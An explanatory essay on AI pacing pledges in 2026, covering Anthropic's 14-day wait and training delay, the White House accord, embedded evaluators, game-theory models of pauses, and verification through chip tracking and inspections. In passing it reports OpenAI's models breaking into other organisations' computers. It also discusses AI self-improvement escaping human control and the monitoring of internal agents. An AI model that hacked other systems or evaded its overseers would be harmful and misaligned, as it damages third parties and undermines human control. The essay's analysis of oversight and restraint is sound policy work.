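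Amodei hoped that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. By his own estimate of their lead over China, democracies probably cannot gain that much time by themselves. They would need China to slow down too, or a longer lead, which is one reason he wants to keep American export controls. Democracies could slow down for longer if Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow China's too.

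He described several possible agreements with China (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

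### The replies and a dare

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time that Saturday. An hour later Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12.30 p.m. That evening Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed working through.

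Only Altman promised to do anything. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added "we will do the same", in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes in full. This exchange looks a little like the opening moves in Osgood's GRIT. Altman replied within two and a half hours, and his promise was easy to make because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

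That night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that the companies might want rules to protect them from competitors. In August he had argued that a regulator would make companies queue for approval of their AI models and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune (2026).

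His two positions are somewhat inconsistent, because if restraint helps China, voluntary restraint should help it too. But the dare was a reasonable test of sincerity, since a company gives up nothing by calling for a law that may never pass. Bidgood and Revill similarly advised governments that a concession is more convincing when the side making it gives something up.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to sustain against Amodei's detailed November proposals. He opposed letting a federal law replace most state laws on AI safety, and said obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted light, predictable regulation would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Large companies can still afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Anthropic might gain from such a law even if that was not its aim.

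Altman answered within days, welcoming a federal framework but saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) gives his position as "Pacing is not stopping." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices. One apparent sacrifice was that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public, which Altman said would leave it freer to work on safety. But the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was unlikely to lack the money to continue.

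Altman also described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon learn how hard it was to get all the frontier developers to agree.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

The evaluators produced results sooner than any other part of the plan. Amodei wanted them to have offices, access badges and company laptops, and cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, whose researchers examined internal data and interviewed employees. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the acceleration due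 to AI itself. The access was valuable because outsiders could not have measured this from the company's published models alone, although it did not slow AI development.

OpenAI had also asked METR for an outside review of its summer incidents. Such a review is narrower than the standing access Altman promised, because it ends when the investigators finish examining the incident.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,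 notes that it was voluntary. The accord mentioned future laws only vaguely.

The accord covered how companies control their models, and none of its reported terms required them to slow down. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day not to stifle AI. Sacks, who had demanded voluntary action two weeks earlier, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

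On the first day of self-policing, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Internal controls are of limited use if managers can ignore the findings. Outside auditors and independent directors are meant to address this problem, but companies can ignore them too under a voluntary accord.

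The accord became more specific in December. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The deadlines are clear, and outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder for them to tell whether the auditor has changed anything.

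### The 14-day wait

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo testing and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and bar developers from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds without better safety and security. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced two steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

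In one pledge, Anthropic said that for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. For legislation, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could then increase. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) linked the difference to the pressure on developers to keep up in the race and satisfy investors.

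The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed. If the new model makes research g times as fast, a wait of w days sets research back by w(1 − 1/g) days. The table shows this delay for three invented values of g.

| Effect of the new model on research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
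|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR found that the speed of progress had roughly doubled over a year. Anthropic produced several models in that time, so the speedup from one new model is probably closer to the top row. At present, the 14-day wait may set Anthropic back only a few days per model.

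The wait would matter more in the situation Amodei fears most, in which each model quickly builds a better one without human involvement. Even if building each model took almost no time, a 14-day wait would limit the process to about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. Amodei claims only that the 14-day wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

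In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a wait of 14 days per model generation absurdly short. He supposes that humans lose control after six more generations, and generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss by only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September, but Häggström would not be satisfied with that either. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

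Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone can build such AI safely. Amodei believes it is possible, and writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise is conditional on a change in the company's own opinion. Delaying each model by a few more weeks will hardly help if Häggström is right about the danger, but it could be worthwhile if Amodei is right and researchers use the time well. Amodei still has to explain why 14 days is enough for Anthropic when he wants the law to start at 60.

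### The delay in training

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. No incident prompted the delay, unlike the pauses earlier in the autumn. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total does not show how many were serious.

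Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the gap between rivals is three months, six weeks is half of it. The delay may lose less ground than that, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and start the January run with a better design. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

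Eadicicco reported that the company had also held back one frontier model from full internal use and paused general releases of new ones. The release pause was easier because Anthropic had just released a new model. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before Anthropic announced the pause, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the model had set a record on its index of capabilities. The nuclear powers also found it easiest to stop testing when they had just finished a series.

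### Whether the two steps have conditions

Neither step is conditional on what rivals do. Amodei calls both voluntary and unilateral, and the stated terms do not provide for ending either one if a competitor goes ahead. The terms also do not require anyone to reciprocate before Anthropic does more.

Their duration is less definite. The 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model and has no end date, but Anthropic is adopting it "as an experiment". Amodei did not promise any notice before ending it, so the company could drop it next year without breaking its word. The training delay runs until January at the earliest, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress, which it will judge itself.

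Häggström says that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Amodei himself only proposes the longer period for legislation, but Häggström's reading is a natural one because a law would bind everybody. On that reading, the arrangement looks much like the EU's old climate offer, with a small unconditional step and a larger one conditional on others acting.

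Amodei's theory is that unilateral steps can still influence competitors through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such refusals. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he defended the company's record in October by listing costly choices it had made, including holding back its Mythos model for four months.

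The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the hiring effect is real. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which pushes others to race, and that its safety standards are "woefully inadequate" as an end point. He agrees with Amodei that Congress should set minimum rules and leave states free to go further. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's theory, but OpenAI has not publicly matched the 14-day wait.

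### What rivals did instead

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposal, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable "superintelligence", or AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. It also argues that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these as limits for AI companies to agree on together. OpenAI did not say it would observe them alone, and it called continuing to build smarter AI "imperative".

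Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that rises only after someone has demonstrated safety could still delay a dangerous model. But the limit will not restrain anyone unless developers agree on where it starts and who can raise it.

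Meanwhile, companies kept releasing products. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's record, according to Epoch AI. Google signed the White House accord, but neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceX appears to have announced a delay of its own. On 10 November, Musk predicted that his company's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times reported. In September, he may have meant only that others should slow down, or that everyone should slow down together.

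Chinese developers made no comparable pledges. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Bloomberg reported a new flagship model from Alibaba in mid-November. Moonshot didn't slow its releases, but according to The Next Web, it did remove material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, which made the model worse at hacking.

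The US and Chinese governments went a little further in September, when the White House took steps during a Chinese state visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in his second essay. A hotline does not limit either country's AI progress. It resembles the link that Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on in June 1963, before they had settled anything about nuclear testing.

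## How far the nuclear and climate precedents apply to AI

In nuclear testing and climate policy, governments made promises about explosions and emissions, which outsiders can measure fairly well. The AI pledges of 2026 came from companies and concern research that outsiders mostly cannot observe. These differences make conditional restraint harder for AI in several ways, though AI also has some advantages that testing and emissions lacked.

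### Work that outsiders cannot see

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so seismologists can often detect it from another continent. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. But an AI company may train a model for months and then use it internally before anyone outside knows it exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by an organisation that assesses AI models, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use. It adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A competitor clause that is triggered by a rival's release, as OpenAI's is, may therefore take effect long after the danger began.

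Small violations also matter more in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two AI models from 2024, with less computing power than eight H100s, a standard AI chip. Nobody can reliably find a cluster that small. The secret hydronuclear experiments of 1960 were just as hard to detect, but they contributed almost nothing to new warheads. Many ideas that work in small AI experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips, which would make it somewhat easier to find.

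### What a few months of secrecy could be worth

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive in any repeated game. Gan (2026) argues in the economics paper *Agreements Have a Clock* that in AI this problem gets worse the longer a pause lasts.

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes longer than six months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to copy as the gap closes. If copying contributes u times as much to the follower's speed as its own research does, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. When copying provides 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and six months becomes twelve. A leader can therefore slow down for longer than its apparent lead before the follower catches up.

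If both countries pause, their stocks of chips still grow, so the later a country secretly resumes, the faster it moves. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A country therefore gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. The table shows how quickly inspectors must work, on average, to reach that chance.

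| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up by cheating | Average time to discovery that just deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

Better monitoring costs more, and with Gan's figures, neither country would pay to detect violations in less than 18 months on average. The agreement therefore stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

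The payoffs are invented, so the dates mean little, but the direction is plausible. The nuclear moratoria had a milder version of the problem. Untested designs accumulated, but they did not help anyone build the next warhead faster, whereas AI models and chips speed up AI research.

The result depends heavily on what counts as losing. Gan treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even if the follower's lead is temporary. But in the same example, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, months of secret work are much less dangerous.

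### Companies, investors and the law

A government that keeps a moratorium has to satisfy its generals and voters, whereas a company has to satisfy investors, who can sell their shares if it falls behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself. Companies also have to contend with antitrust law, which governments do not.

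Unlike countries, however, companies are subject to a government. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers government regulation the more hopeful route. He suggests that a neutral regulator could require each company to show that its next step was safe, much as regulators certify aircraft. The companies could keep competing without revealing their secrets to each other. The nuclear and climate cases lacked such a regulator, and having one would make restraint considerably easier among companies in one country. It would not restrain companies in other countries, and Carlsmith is still fairly pessimistic about whether even domestic regulation will be good enough.

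### Safeguards that others can copy

A promise to match a rival's AI safeguards is easier to keep than a promise to match its emissions cuts, because safeguards can be shared. If Germany pays to cut its emissions, France still has to pay for its own cuts. But if a company invents a better way to stop its models helping terrorists, it can publish the method, and its rivals can adopt it for far less than it cost to develop. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and that future breakthroughs may well come from China. A promise to match safeguards can also help a wider agreement last. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both sides extends the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

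Sharing safeguards has limits. A safeguard that is easy to copy can still make a product less useful, as Moonshot found when it removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. Carlsmith mentions, for example, that safety research can reveal valuable technical secrets. Copied safeguards also do not slow AI development, so they help little if the danger comes from the speed of progress.

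### When the danger falls on the developer

Carlsmith argues that AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever builds an uncontrollable AI would be among its victims.

He gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, because winning is slightly safer than losing and you would rather be in charge. If your rival holds back, though, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will chase hares if they expect the others to leave. Neither side wants to break mutual restraint as long as it believes the other will keep to it.

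Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. The two accounts differ mainly over how dangerous it is for one country to break out alone, and Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 20 per cent. If the chance were above 34 per cent and the rest of the example stayed the same, breaking out would be worth less than holding back, so neither country would need inspectors to deter it.

Countries had a weaker form of this incentive to limit nuclear tests and emissions. Fallout harmed the testing country's own people, but the country could reduce that harm by testing underground instead of stopping. A carbon price reduces air pollution at home, but that benefit justifies only part of the cut in emissions.

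Danger to the developer is a good reason for mutual restraint but a weaker one for holding back alone. In Carlsmith's example, a country that stops while its rival rushes faces a higher risk than if it had raced and won. Stopping alone makes sense if a second racing developer would add a lot of danger. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement.

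### Counting chips and data centres

Most proposals for verifying a slowdown start with chips, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into tracking new chips, monitoring declared data centres and finding hidden ones. They think tracking new chips is feasible, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three make the high-speed memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

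Existing chips are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. How hard the buildings are to find depends on their size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
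|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Those figures assume that nobody is hiding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government conceals its sites, outsiders cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on detecting secret data centres.

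Hidden chips become more useful as methods improve. Carlsmith uses an estimate from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If AI doubled the rate of improvement, both times would halve. But a pause might slow improvement, because fewer people would be working on new methods.

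### Inspecting training runs

Inspectors who can see inside a data centre can check much more than its size. They could rerun part of a declared training job to check the company's description of it, or review the code for new methods. Scher thinks the code review would be especially valuable. A secret team could test ideas on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large one to train its final model. If all the large clusters are under inspection, unfamiliar methods in their training code would reveal the team's work. The review would miss a project that did all its research and training on hidden chips.

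AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler but much more intrusive system. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the article, this needs no new technology, since many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could tell whether a company was letting AI design its successors without human involvement, which satellites cannot detect.

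An obvious objection is that inspectors would also learn the company's secrets. The article replies that spies and departing employees already carry those secrets out. Carlsmith takes the objection more seriously. If each country suspects the other of running a hidden project, everything the other's inspectors learn could speed that project up and shorten the pause. But he grants that this may not matter if security is bad enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well companies can protect their secrets, since with better security, inspections would reveal more that had not already leaked.

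The article's main precedent is the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build them, but someone reading an AI company's code sees the design itself. The inspections show that rivals can tolerate foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but they are weaker evidence about whether rivals would hand over their best methods.

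### Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

The companies plan to admit evaluators from independent organisations. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends first assessing how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising the alarm.

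An evaluator might also help with competitor clauses, since it could read the evidence a company keeps from its rivals and report only whether the company has met the condition.

That works only if the evaluator is independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or the company ignores their findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. Even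 with full access, an evaluator at one organisation would learn nothing about a secret project at another.

Whistleblowers are one of the few ways to find a secret AI project, and Scher ranks them, along with ordinary intelligence work, as probably the most effective. He suggests offering informants asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group small enough for investigators to watch. But whistleblowing may become less effective once AI can do most of the research, because a hidden data centre will then need few human experts and fewer people will be able to inform on it.

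### The argument over nuclear analogies

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, argue that AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification but often confuse two forms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian reactors to bombs. In arms control, the parties to an agreement check on each other, sometimes with inspectors and sometimes remotely. Accounting for AI chips is closer to the agency's work, while American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory would be closer to arms control.

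Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. This is a problem for the claim in AI Frontiers that an AI slowdown lacks only political will, since the test ban talks lacked political will for decades. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between experts. The American seismologists' work in Kazakhstan in 1986 is an encouraging example.

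Their advice to avoid worst-case thinking is harder to apply to AI. They warn that uncertainty about a rival can lead governments into harmful choices, and that a treaty that must catch every violation will probably never be signed. Gan's figures partly support them, since a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of avoiding timely detection. Governments could accept that risk for one small nuclear test, but it would be much harder to accept for AI if a single violation could give a rival a decisive lead or cause a catastrophe.

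Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that officials have used them to argue for racing to develop AI. A 2024 report to Congress, for example, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. She also notes that AI does harm differently from nuclear weapons, when people misuse a model after a company has released it. Nuclear weapons are not released to the public, so a ban modelled on the test ban treaties could miss much of the danger. She does find the analogy useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company.

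Gibbons disagrees with Panda and McKeon less than it seems. She takes her point about public release from a Foreign Affairs essay by Panda and Chris LaRoche. Panda and McKeon draw on nuclear history to explain how rivals check on each other, and that lesson does not depend on AI resembling a bomb. Gibbons also wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and verified restraint is one way to gain that time.

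### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and his doubts

Carlsmith argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if developers do not have enough of it, everyone may die. He weighs this against the risks of delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that, but a pause of decades might not.

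His doubts are about what governments would have to do to make restraint work. Ruling out secret research everywhere could require surveillance that is itself frightening. An international body that decides who may proceed could acquire dangerous power, a concern close to Gibbons' worry about individual leaders. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states. AI Frontiers partly answers these doubts by arguing that modest intervention now would avoid massive overreach later, when governments are reacting to an emergency. That is plausible for inspections of known companies, but finding hidden projects requires the most surveillance and gets harder as AI needs fewer chips.

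Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could probably hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. He prefers rules that say, at each new level of capability, what developers must show before going further, rather than one long pause.
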